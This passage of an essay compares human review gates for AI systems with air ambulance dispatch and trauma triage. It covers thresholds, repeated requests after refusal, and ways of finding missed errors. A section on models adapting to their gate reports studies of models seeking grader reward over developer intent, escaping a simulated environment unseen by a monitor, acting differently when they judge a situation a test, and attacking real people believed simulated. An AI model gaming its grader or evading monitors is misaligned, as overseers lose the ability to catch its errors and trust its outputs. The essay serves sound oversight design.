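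Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic recommends it to people who would otherwise switch off permission requests, and advises against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. Stopping 83% of overreaching actions is clearly better than having no review. It could be worse than having a user read every request, though a user who has already approved hundreds of harmless commands may not be reading closely. An agent that can delete a production database should still have to wait for a person's approval or work on a copy.

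## Keeping the decision independent of those with a stake in it

A person's approval is a safeguard only if they are free to refuse. An air ambulance pilot who knows that a child is dying can find it very hard to refuse a flight, even in weather that would normally keep the helicopter on the ground. US guidance therefore has medical staff decide whether the patient needs the flight and the pilot decide separately whether it is safe. The helicopter goes only if both answers are yes.

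### Why the pilot shouldn't know about the patient

The FAA's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Operations* (2015) recommends leaving the patient's condition out of the risk analysis and not telling the pilot about it before the decision whether to fly. Operators don't have to follow this guidance. The FAA also wants managers to stop calling flights "missions", a word from military flying, where planners accept some losses.

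A pilot who knows nothing about the patient can't weigh the danger to the crew against the benefit to the patient, as the earlier crash-risk calculation did. But wanting to fly can change the pilot's estimate of the danger. In that calculation, the flight saved about 0.008 expected lives for a patient with an even chance of serious injury. If fog brings a 1 in 100 chance of a crash that kills all three crew, the expected loss is 0.03 lives and the helicopter should not fly. A pilot who estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 gets an expected loss of 0.003 lives and takes off. Hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by looking at the sky, so a slight bias toward flying is enough to reverse the decision.

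Three US physicians' associations give similar advice in a joint position statement, *Appropriate Air Medical Services Utilization and Recommendations for Integration* (2021). They want the risk of every flight weighed against its likely benefit, but the pilot should learn about the patient only after deciding that conditions are safe to fly in. Everyone on board must agree to go, without coercion, and any of them can ask to abort.

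In their review of US reports from 2013 to 2023, Baumgartner and colleagues describe a case in which the decision to fly was not independent. The pilot took off at night into cloud or fog, became disoriented and lost control. Investigators thought that a fixation on completing the mission had probably led him to go, although the patient could have travelled by road. They learned of the pressure on him from text messages he had exchanged with a friend before take-off.

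Such evidence rarely survives a fatal crash. Baumgartner and colleagues found errors of judgement in 22 of 53 accident reports, but pressure on the pilot and similar problems of safety culture in only two. The same problems appeared in 14 of 102 voluntary reports. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because pilots who died can't explain their decisions and voluntary reports include only what people chose to disclose.

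Withholding the patient's condition from pilots removes only one source of pressure. Pilots also described pressure to take off quickly and to keep the helicopter available. One delayed reporting a fault partly because the company "would probably not like" it.

### A limit set before the call

Under the current text of the US rule 14 CFR 135.617, in the eCFR's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements* (2014), the pilot must complete and sign a risk worksheet before the first leg of each operation. The worksheet covers the route, landing site and fuel, the weather, and human factors such as fatigue. The operator must also have a procedure for finding out whether another operator has refused the same flight, and strategies for reducing the risks the pilot identifies. If the risk exceeds a level the operator has set in advance, a manager must approve the flight.

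The FAA suggests scoring each hazard for likelihood and severity, then combining the scores into a total. The rule for managers is therefore an escalation threshold, since someone has to approve any flight whose total is above a cut-off. Its main strength is that the operator chooses the cut-off before anyone knows who the patient is or what the flight would earn.

The pilot still supplies the scores, and can keep the total under the limit by rating the fog as less dangerous than it is. Operators must therefore have a control centre, but only if they have ten or more air ambulance helicopters. A specialist at the centre verifies every entry and confirms in writing that the flight can go safely.

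A second signature helps only if the second person has good information. In the accident involving the text messages, the control centre had given the pilot incorrect weather information because of a software problem. People already knew about the problem but had no procedure for dealing with it.

Air ambulance pilots also have little time for the analysis. According to the FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions*, they almost always fly alone and often have less than ten minutes for it and the rest of their planning. Kurt Skultin, an FAA inspector and former air ambulance pilot, calls the analysis "a great step forward for safety" because it gives structure to something many experienced pilots did by instinct, though this is his informed opinion and not a measured effect. Some of the voluntary reports that Baumgartner and colleagues read describe pilots who skipped the analysis.

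The rule also leaves a conflict of interest in place. The company that earns money from the flight chooses the limit and employs the manager who can approve a flight above it. The FAA has to approve the company's risk analysis, but the rule doesn't specify a number for the limit.

### Asking until someone accepts

When one operator refuses a hospital's request, the hospital can call others. People in the field call this helicopter shopping if the first operator refused for safety reasons. The joint statement reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, has linked helicopter shopping and a related practice by operators to several crashes that killed or badly injured people.

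Some invented figures show why it is dangerous to ask one operator after another until one accepts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe to fly, and each operator refuses 90% of the unsafe ones. If callers ask only one operator, five unsafe flights go ahead. If they try up to five operators, whose mistakes are independent, about 20 go ahead. Operators looking at the same fog will probably make similar mistakes, so the real increase should be smaller. Even so, whether a flight goes ahead depends on the most optimistic operator asked.

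A refusal is also useful information for the next operator. In this example, the first operator refuses 45 unsafe requests and 95 safe ones, so 32% of the refused requests are unsafe, compared with 5% of all requests. An unsafe request is nine times as likely to be refused as a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 9). An operator who doesn't hear about the refusal will underestimate the danger.

The associations tell requesters not to shop for a helicopter. They recommend sending requests through a central coordinating centre and telling every later operator about each refusal and the reason for it. Operators should also always ask about earlier refusals. A second operator may still have good grounds to accept, such as better equipment for flying in cloud or a base on the clear side of a storm. If the first operator refused because its helicopter was under repair or no pilot was available, the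 refusal isn't evidence about whether the flight is safe, and the FAA says it shouldn't count towards the risk.

Operators can create the same problem through "reverse helicopter shopping", in which they look for flights that others have turned down and offer to take them. The associations say this practice was named as a potential cause of a 2019 crash.

### Who gains from fewer escalations

The joint statement lists several commercial reasons to accept a doubtful flight, including competition for patients, preferred-provider agreements with hospitals and monthly quotas for crews. Federal programmes limit what ground ambulances can charge, while the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 protects much of an air ambulance's bill from regulation. The people who request a flight may also benefit. For example, a rural ambulance service can call a helicopter to keep its own vehicle in the area, leaving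 the patient with a much larger bill. The associations strongly discourage this. Their statement doesn't measure how many flights these incentives cause.

For AI systems, the commercial pressure usually runs the other way. A helicopter flight brings in money, so the pressure is towards over-triage and unsafe flights. A human review costs money, so the pressure is towards under-triage. The developer can advertise an assistant that rarely interrupts anyone, the deploying firm needs fewer reviewers, and the user gets an answer sooner. (A contractor who charges for each review would gain from more escalations.)

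The benefits office has this incentive too. If it ignores claimants' losses and counts only its own $15 cost for a wrong letter, it saves money by releasing drafts with a one-in-four chance of error, and a manager could do that thousands of times and stay within budget.

### Who should set the threshold, and who may change it

The office's managers know the work and the length of the queue, so it would be unwise to exclude them. They could propose a threshold for approval by a group whose budget doesn't depend on the number of reviews, such as an audit team that includes claimants' representatives. The FAA has a similar role when it approves an operator's risk analysis. The audit team should approve the threshold's actual value as well as the procedure.

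Whoever scores the drafts shouldn't have to consider how long the review queue is. A shortage of reviewers can be a good reason to raise the threshold for review, but a named person should do it openly and for a fixed period. If scorers start rating drafts as safer on busy days, nobody can tell later whether a draft was rated safe because it was safe or because there were too few reviewers.

It makes sense to let more people increase human review than reduce it, just as anyone on board can ask to abort a flight. A caseworker could hold any letter, or lower the escalation threshold for one type of letter for a day, but raising the threshold would need the audit team's approval. Needless escalations tire reviewers, so a temporary change should expire unless someone renews it.

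A software update can change how many drafts the gate escalates even if the cut-off stays the same. If the vendor's new version gives every draft a lower risk score, fewer drafts will be escalated. The vendor should have to warn the office before changing how the scores work. Users should also have only limited control over escalation. Someone using a coding agent can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but not to a database that other people depend on.

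The office also needs a rule for when an agent resubmits a refused action. A second reviewer is sometimes justified, for example when the first couldn't read the claimant's language, but the first refusal and its reason should go with the request. A software agent can repeat a request far more easily than a hospital can phone other operators, so the refusal should apply to the action itself, however the agent rewords the request. Someone should also check whether a team with a target for approvals is taking on work that others have refused, which would be the office's version of reverse shopping.

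An approval should lapse if the action changes. The FAA says that worsening weather or another material change should prompt crews to reconsider whether to fly. Similarly, permission to delete one folder shouldn't cover a different folder that the agent finds later. Aviation practice makes all these arrangements plausible for AI, but it isn't evidence that they work for AI.

### A model can adapt to the gate

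The deepest flaw in the comparison with helicopter dispatch is that a trained model can adapt to the criteria for calling in a reviewer. In dispatch, callers can learn which words bring a helicopter, and a pilot can skew a worksheet, but a broken pelvis stays the same when a trauma panel revises its criteria.

If the developer keeps training the assistant on the office's results and rewards it for every letter that goes out without review, training strengthens whatever habits led to that outcome. Some of these habits are good, such as getting the payment figure right. Others only make a wrong letter look like the ones the gate lets through. The assistant doesn't need to intend this, because the reward is the same whether it does or not.

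The office might mistake the result for progress. The earlier warning sign appears in 50% of wrong drafts and 10% of good ones, so a gate that uses it escalates 1,080 drafts a day, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose that after more training the sign appears in only 10% of wrong drafts and 2% of good ones. Escalations fall by 80%, to 216 a day, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers still find errors in 9% of the drafts they open. But the assistant writes as many wrong letters as before, and 180 of them now go out without review each day instead of 100.

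*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training can teach a model to seek reward from its grader, the process that scores its work. The paper also counts a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader. A model that seeks its grader's reward behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

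Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that made it choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
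|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the preference changed comparatively little.

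These versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often released models behave this way. Still, an assistant that has learned to follow its grader could also learn to avoid escalation if the grader penalises escalating.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that a monitor can serve as a gate, because what it detects can trigger human review. AISI has also looked at newer models. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

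The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports on a test in which AISI asked models to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off and told it to try, so the result measures ability more than inclination. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions.

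AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes related figures from Anthropic. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked a choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the behaviour changed, or by how much, so the model might have been more careful or less. Either way, an office that tests its gate on staged cases can't assume that the assistant will behave the same way in real work.

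Thinking that a situation is a test can also lead a model to do real harm. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A gate that reads a model's reasoning therefore shouldn't lower the risk score because the model says that nothing is real.

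### Training a model to escalate well

Training can also improve escalation. The fine-tuned Qwen model described earlier chose correctly between acting and escalating in at least 98% of cases when it had a reliable accuracy figure. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and didn't reward the model for avoiding review. In the o3 experiment, the late version broke its promise least often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a model that does what its grader rewards may escalate well if the grader rewards good escalation. This could fail when the model believes that nobody is checking, or when the grader can't recognise a bad decision.

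Basing the assistant's reward on the benefits office's costs would be better than counting escalations. Training could penalize the assistant $4 for each escalation and $100 for each wrong letter it sends without review. If reviewers catch every error in escalated letters, the assistant minimizes its expected penalty by escalating when the chance of error is above 4%, as the office wants. But training can only penalize errors that someone finds. If the office finds 30% of them, an unescalated error carries an average penalty of $30, and the threshold rises to 13%. A penalty of $333 for each error found would bring the threshold back to 4%, unless training also makes the errors harder to find.

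The developer can make adaptation harder by keeping one risk score out of training, such as a score based on errors that caseworkers have recorded. Training then can't adjust the assistant to that score directly. However, if the developer tries 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the fewest escalations under that score, the choice favours versions whose errors the score happens to miss.

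## Finding the cases the gate missed

When Gate A escalates a good draft, a caseworker opens it and can see that nothing was wrong. When the gate misses an error, the letter goes out with 9,500 correct ones, and probably nobody at the office notices. Caseworkers will therefore complain about the 300 needless escalations but not the ten misses, and a manager who relies on their complaints will keep raising the threshold.

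Trauma services get the same lopsided feedback. A trauma centre sees every patient who arrives needlessly with minor injuries, but when a crew takes a severely injured patient to another hospital, the patient appears only in that hospital's records.

### How trauma services search for misses

Researchers find those patients by linking ambulance records to hospital records, including those of hospitals without a trauma centre. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, did this for four English regions over four months. Ambulances in those regions had taken 47,513 people with more than trivial injuries to hospital, too many to check one by one. The researchers therefore took a random sample, which gave them 1,853 usable records. They also added every patient in the national trauma registry who met their definition of major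 trauma and whose ambulance record they could match. Most matches relied on a shared report number. When that failed, research paramedics compared details such as the ambulance's call sign, and a second person confirmed each match.

The random sample contained only 55 patients with major trauma, enough to estimate the under-triage rate to within about 13 percentage points. Adding the registry cases raised the number to 959 and narrowed the margin to about three points. But the combined sample has far too many severe injuries to represent ordinary work. In that sample, 82% of the patients crews had flagged had major trauma, while the figure for all patients was about 22%. Anyone who adds known cases to a random sample has to correct for this before calculating what share of escalations were needed.

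Crews had flagged 46.7% of the patients with major trauma, which meant taking them to a major trauma centre and phoning ahead. The under-triage rate was therefore 53.3%, more than ten times the 5% target. It fell to 42.5% if patients taken there without a phone call also counted as flagged, and to 20% if only patients who needed an urgent intervention were included.

Linking records often works less well than this. *Database quality assessment in research in paramedicine* reports that several studies matched only 15 to 88% of trauma patients to their hospital outcomes. If the unmatched patients went mostly to small hospitals with poor records, the search will miss the cases it was meant to find.

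Someone also has to search for the missed cases. Norway requires its hospitals to report severely injured patients whom no trauma team met on arrival, and staff look for them in dispatch logs, emergency department records and diagnosis codes. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025) reports that 28 of the 38 hospitals search systematically, seven search less thoroughly and three don't search. Because a hospital that doesn't search can appear to have missed no one, Ringdal and colleagues counted only the hospitals that search systematically. In those hospitals, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) were under-triaged in 2023.

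The true rate is probably a little higher, because the registry is missing some patients whom no trauma team met. The registry's audit of eight hospitals found that it included only 92.2% of eligible patients, and that no trauma team had met any of the missing ones.

### How far services are from the target

In the United States, Newgard and colleagues cite under-triage of 14 to 34% across all ages. These figures describe what crews did, and crews don't always follow the guideline. One study in *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* compared crews' decisions with strict use of the 2011 guideline on the same patients. Crews missed 33.8% of the severely injured and over-triaged 12.2% of the others. Strict use of the guideline would have cut the misses to 8.9% but raised over-triage to 64.2%.

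Some misses happen because the rule fails to flag a patient, and others because a person doesn't act on the rule. At the hospital in North Norway that Hønsi and colleagues studied, 63% of the missed patients had met at least one written criterion for calling the trauma team. The benefits office should record which kind of miss let each wrong letter through, because the remedies differ. The gate needs a better signal or a lower threshold if it never flagged the letter, but the office needs more reviewers or fewer escalations if the letter was flagged and nobody read it.

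Better rules may not be enough to reach 5%. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) applied 22 sets of triage rules to the English records. The most sensitive set still missed 28% of adults with major trauma and flagged 24% of those without it.

The same researchers doubt that 5% is the right goal. Only 3.1% of the injured patients had major trauma, and earlier economic studies had found that finding the last few missed cases costs more than it is worth. Their preferred rules catch 37% of major trauma but flag only 5% of other patients. Those rules are the best choice for a service willing to accept 6 to 16 needless responses for each patient found, a threshold of about 6% to 14%. A service that considers a miss more serious than that should choose different rules.

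### Who gets missed

An average can hide a group that the system serves badly. English crews flagged 80.6% of children under 16 with major trauma but only 22.7% of patients over 90. In the American review, studies that covered all four steps of the guideline found under-triage of 16 to 35% in children and 20 to 72% in older adults. Newgard and colleagues cite under-triage as high as 51% for children, and report that half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres.

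Even these studies can leave out the worst cases. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* (Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita, 2026) found under-triage of 23.4% among children who reached the centre's intensive care unit. The data don't include children who died on the way or were never transferred from another hospital.

Older people are hard to triage because the usual warning signs work poorly for them. *Optimising prehospital trauma triage for older adults* explains that many are hurt in low falls at home, and that age, illness and medication change how their pulse and blood pressure respond to injury. In their study of helicopter dispatch in south-east England, Griggs and colleagues found that consciousness was also a poor guide. Among 410 older patients whose only injury was to the head, the median consciousness score was 14 out of 15, close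 to normal, yet 28% needed a general anaesthetic before reaching hospital.

In that study, 24.5% of the older patients got a helicopter only because an ambulance crew asked for one, which took about half an hour longer than an immediate dispatch. Many of these patients were near misses, whom the dispatch desk passed over and the ambulance crew caught late. But the study covers only patients whom a helicopter team attended, so it leaves out older people for whom nobody requested a helicopter.

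Missed patients aren't always harmed. *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?* compared 10,899 Dutch patients aged 70 or over. Those treated outside major trauma centres had 41% lower odds of dying, though their injuries were also less severe. In England, fewer than 1% of the patients whom crews didn't flag went on to need an urgent intervention, at any age. Crews may be judging correctly that some very old patients would gain little from a distant trauma centre, or they may be giving up on people too soon. We can't tell which from the miss rate alone.

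### Racial gaps and the AMPT score

Race should have no bearing on who needs a helicopter, so a racial gap in helicopter use is harder to defend. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Use of Helicopter Transport After Severe Trauma* (2025) covers 341,286 severely injured Americans who needed urgent surgery or intensive care. Helicopters carried 21.8% of the White patients, 8.7% of the Black patients and 6.8% of the Asian patients. Some of the difference may reflect where people live, because a short drive is often quicker than a flight, but the gaps remained large after statistical adjustment.

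*Air Medical Prehospital Triage Score and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* examined whether a written score could close such gaps. It used the records of 307,831 patients in Pennsylvania from 2000 to 2020 and left out journeys under five miles. Black, Asian and Hispanic patients were significantly less likely to fly than White patients. The researchers then worked out how each patient would have travelled under the AMPT score, and found no significant link between race or ethnicity and flying.

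This is encouraging, but no crew in the study used the score to make that choice. The score contains only clinical findings, so it can produce a racial gap only if those recorded findings differ between groups. In practice, distance, weather, helicopter availability and the crew's judgement would also affect the decision, and they could bring back some of the gap. A score also wouldn't change how far poor neighbourhoods are from helicopter bases, and neighbourhood deprivation accounted for 13 to 40% of the link between race and transport, depending on the measure.

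Two groups of patients can be flown at the same rate even if serious injuries are missed more often in one group. Suppose the assistant makes twice as many errors in letters to one group of claimants, and the gate escalates the same share of letters for everyone. That group may receive many more uncorrected mistakes, even though escalation looks fair. The office needs to compare under-triage rates between groups as well as escalation rates.

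### Random checks of released drafts

The benefits office can start as the English researchers did, with a random sample. Each day a caseworker checks some of the drafts that the gate didn't escalate, without knowing their scores. The difficulty is that errors among them are so rare. Gate A leaves ten in 9,510, so a check of 500 drafts misses all ten with a probability of about

(1 − 500 ÷ 9,510)¹⁰ = 0.58

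An error found in the sample stands for about 19 in all the released drafts (9,510 ÷ 500). If reviewers have also found the 190 errors among the escalated drafts, the office can estimate its under-triage rate:

| Errors found in 500 drafts | Estimated misses that day | Estimated under-triage rate | How often Gate A would give this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| 1 | 19 | 9% | 32% |
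| 2 | 38 | 17% | 8% |
| 3 or more | 57 or more | 23% or more | 1% |

The daily figure is never the true rate of 5%. The gate looks perfect on most days and poor on most of the others, although it has not changed. A manager who reacts to each day's figure would be adjusting the threshold in response to noise.

The results become useful when the office adds them up over weeks. If a share r of released drafts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. So after n clean checks, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). Gate A's ten misses, the most that the 5% target allows, are 0.105% of released drafts. Showing that the rate is lower than this takes about 2,850 clean checks (3 ÷ 0.00105).

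That requirement applies if the gate misses nothing. If it misses five errors a day, half the number allowed, the office would need around 10,000 checks to show that the gate meets the target, because the checkers would find about five errors along the way. If the gate misses exactly 5%, no amount of checking can show that it meets the target.

At three minutes a draft, 3,000 checks take 150 hours. The five caseworkers have 5.5 hours a day to spare after Gate A's escalations, so they could check about 100 drafts a day and finish in six weeks. The checkers will also miss some errors, especially when only about one draft in 950 is wrong. If they spot 80% of errors, the office needs about 3,570 clean checks instead of 2,850.

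### Looking where errors are likelier

The office can find more errors with the same effort if it checks more of the drafts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 951 released drafts closest to the threshold, a tenth of all those released, contain eight of the ten errors. If caseworkers check 400 of those and 100 of the rest, the chance of finding no errors falls from 58% to about 1%.

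The office then has to weight the errors it finds. An error from the band near the threshold stands for about 2.4 errors (951 ÷ 400), while an error from the rest stands for about 86. Counting them equally would badly understate the misses among drafts that the gate scored as safe.

A fair number of checks should stay random instead of all going to borderline drafts. Some models give wrong answers with very high confidence, as the tests of stated confidence showed, and those errors would be far below the threshold. If all ten errors were there, the same plan would find none of them 89% of the time.

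### Planted errors

The office can also plant errors in good drafts, by changing a payment figure or a deadline, and see whether the gate escalates the altered drafts. This needs far fewer checks than sampling released drafts, because every planted draft is known to be wrong. If the gate catches all of 60 planted errors, the office can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its under-triage rate is below 5%. Reaching the same conclusion from released drafts would take about 2,850 checks that found no errors. With 400 planted errors, the office could estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

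However, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Staff tend to invent mistakes they already know about, and a gate that catches every altered date may still miss a misread regulation. The best planted errors are copies of real ones from complaints and earlier checks, with new names and amounts. If the developer has used those cases to tune the gate, the office needs new ones.

Planted errors can also test the reviewers. Placing them among the escalated drafts shows how often reviewers catch mistakes at different times of day. Errors planted among the random checks show how far to trust a check that finds nothing wrong. Someone must remove all the planted errors before the letters are sent.

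They can't show how often the assistant itself makes mistakes, which the office has to measure on real work.

### Complaints, reversals and errors that never surface

Complaints, successful appeals and reversed decisions are the office's nearest equivalent to a trauma registry. Staff should trace each one back to the original draft and record the draft's score, whether the gate escalated it and, if so, what the reviewer did. These cases take little work to collect, and they give staff examples of real misses.

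But complaints are a much poorer record than a trauma registry. A severe injury usually shows up on a scan whichever hospital the patient goes to, while a wrong letter comes to light only if someone objects. In the earlier example of reversible errors, 80% of claimants noticed a wrong letter. Complaints would then reveal eight of Gate A's ten daily misses. The other two would do the most damage, because nobody would correct them. Complaints would also leave out most errors in the claimant's favour.

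The office can find out how many errors complaints miss by checking a random sample of the letters it sent a month ago. If it finds 20 wrong letters and only 12 had led to a complaint, complaints reveal about 60% of errors. It can then correct the other eight.

Some errors leave no trace. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, that person may never apply, and there will be no later record to show the mistake. The comparison with trauma care is weak for these errors, because the only reference standard is another person's opinion, and reviewers often disagree. Two people can judge a sample of answers separately, and the office can report how often they differ alongside the error rate. This check measures whether the gate agrees with reviewers, but it can't detect a mistake that the reviewers share with the assistant.

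### Checking each group separately

Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong drafts each day are addressed to claimants who have someone else managing their money. Gate A misses six of those 20 and four of the other 180. Overall under-triage is still 5%, but it is 30% for this group and about 2% for everyone else.

A random check of all released drafts would take a long time to reveal this. If the group receives 500 letters a day and the gate releases 480 of them, a check of 500 drafts from the whole office would include about 25 of the group's letters. Checking 240 of the group's letters would take 12 hours and have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the six errors.

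The office can't do this every day for every group. It could check one group each week, starting with those most likely to be harmed and least likely to complain. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so the office should take a second sample after a poor result before changing the gate.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold that worked last year may not work now. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults over 11 years at Ontario hospitals with and without trauma centres. Of the severely injured, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Some had made their own way there, so not all of these were crews' mistakes. When new triage rules took full effect in 2015, under-triage immediately fell 15.2% from its previous level. It then rose by 2.4% a year, fast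 enough to undo about 70% of the improvement in five years.

Over-triage fell by 3.8% a year over the same period. When one error rises as the other falls, the threshold has usually moved, and Ontario's crews seem to have become less likely to choose a trauma centre. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews gradually returned to old habits as time passed after their training, but had no paramedic records to confirm this. They recommend continued monitoring and regular feedback to crews.

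Changes in the work can make the gate's scores wrong even if the software stays the same. Suppose a new regulation doubles the assistant's error rate from 2% to 4%, while the gate's warning signs stay as informative as before. Every draft's odds of being wrong roughly double, so a draft the gate scores at 5.5% now has a 10.6% chance of error. The office should either lower the cut-off on the old scores from 10.6% to 5.5%, or recalibrate the scores and keep the cut-off at 10.6%. If it does neither, it will release drafts that are worth reviewing.

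The office needs to run a new test before relying on a new version of the assistant or the gate, or on an assistant whose instructions have changed. It also needs a new test when it starts handling a new type of letter or the mix of claimants changes. If only the costs or the reviewers' accuracy have changed, the scores are still valid and the office can recalculate the threshold without a new test.

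To catch unannounced changes, the office can track the share of drafts escalated and the spread of scores each day with almost no effort, and investigate any sudden shift. The share of escalations that turn out to be needed is less useful as an alarm. In the earlier example of an assistant that adapted to its gate, that share didn't change even though misses rose by 80%.

Clean checks of an old version are weak evidence about a new one. If the vendor updates the assistant every month and the office needs six weeks to gather 3,000 checks, the office will never finish testing a version before the next one replaces it. The office could run planted errors through each update on the first day, check more released drafts for the first week or two, and keep the threshold low until it has the results. It could also ask the vendor for fewer updates.

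### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and those that dispatch emergency services. An assistant that works out entitlements would probably count as high-risk, though one that only words letters might not.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers should be aware that they may rely too much on the AI's output. The article sets no maximum rate for missed errors or needless escalations. It does require at least two competent people to verify an identification made by a remote biometric system, with exceptions for some police and border work.

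None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October 2026. The law presumes that a system meeting such a standard complies with the matching requirement, so a later standard could still introduce numerical limits.

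Trauma care has had published triage targets for years, but publishing them hasn't made services meet them. Norway's registry recommends under-triage below 5% and measured 24%. Hospitals could still compare themselves with the target, but only because the government had made them report the patients they missed. For AI systems, a duty to check released outputs and publish the results would probably do more good than a fixed limit on missed cases. Without that duty, a limit would favour organisations that don't look for their misses, and an organisation could meet it by choosing a denominator that makes its rate look low.
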